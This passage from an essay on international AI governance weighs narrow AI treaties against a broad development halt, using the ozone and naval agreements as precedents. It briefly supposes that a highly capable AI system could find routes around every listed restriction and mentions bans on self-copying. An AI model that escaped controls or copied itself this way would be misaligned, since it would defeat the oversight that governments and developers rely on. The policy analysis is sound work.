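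The treaty's design made it easier to widen. DeSombre, a scholar of environmental politics, stresses that talks began when nobody was sure how serious the damage was or what it would cost to prevent, and that the agreements could adapt as the science changed. The parties can tighten controls on chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each state must ratify.

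The naval and ozone agreements both started with gaps and later covered more. The ozone agreement lasted because countries could replace CFCs at a modest cost and without becoming weaker, whereas a navy that gave up cruisers had no substitute for them. AI currently looks more like the warships, since more capable systems bring military power and no safe substitute is equally useful. If developers could build provably safe systems that were nearly as useful as the others, an AI treaty would be much closer to the ozone case. A visible AI accident might change governments' minds, as the ozone hole did, but unlike the ozone hole it might not leave them time to act.

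### A floor or a halt

Defenders of narrow agreements can accept most of these objections and still argue that a limited agreement gains time and sets a floor that states may raise later. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent, and an agreement covering 30 percent of that risk reduces it to 1.4 percent. Over ten years, the total risk falls from about 18 to about 13 percent. That would be a large benefit, provided the agreement does not increase the remaining risk.

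A narrow agreement would also give states practice in inspecting data centres, comparing proof checkers and responding when a rival appears to have broken the rules. The superpowers gained similar practice from their joint nuclear measurements in 1988. The ozone agreements suggest that institutions for research and monitoring can be useful before any binding limit exists. But governments may stop after the first agreement, particularly if it lets their leaders claim that they have solved the problem.

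Those who want a broad halt reply that no list of properties can be complete. A system more capable than its designers may find routes they never thought of, so the only way to block them all is not to build it. This is the strongest argument for a halt such as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, and it follows from the coverage condition. Finke notes that some people go further and would never allow AI above certain levels of ability, which implies a treaty with no provision for ending it.

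A halt would still leave some risks unaddressed. If it stopped only new training, people could still misuse existing models, and companies could still replace workers with them. A halt would also be harder to keep than a narrow specification. A state that secretly broke a ban on self-copying would gain little, but one that secretly kept developing AI while its rivals had stopped might gain a decisive advantage. Each side would therefore have more reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Fear of a rival's dominance, which narrow specifications fail to address, would also put the greatest strain on a halt.

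A permanent halt would also raise a legal difficulty. Treaties without a termination clause are possible, as the UN Charter shows, but Finke rates this option low on precedent and on respect for sovereignty. Under the international law of treaties, a state can leave such a treaty only in limited circumstances, such as a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the most likely example would be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members. Anyone drafting a halt today can foresee this, so they would do better to say in the treaty what members may do if it happens.
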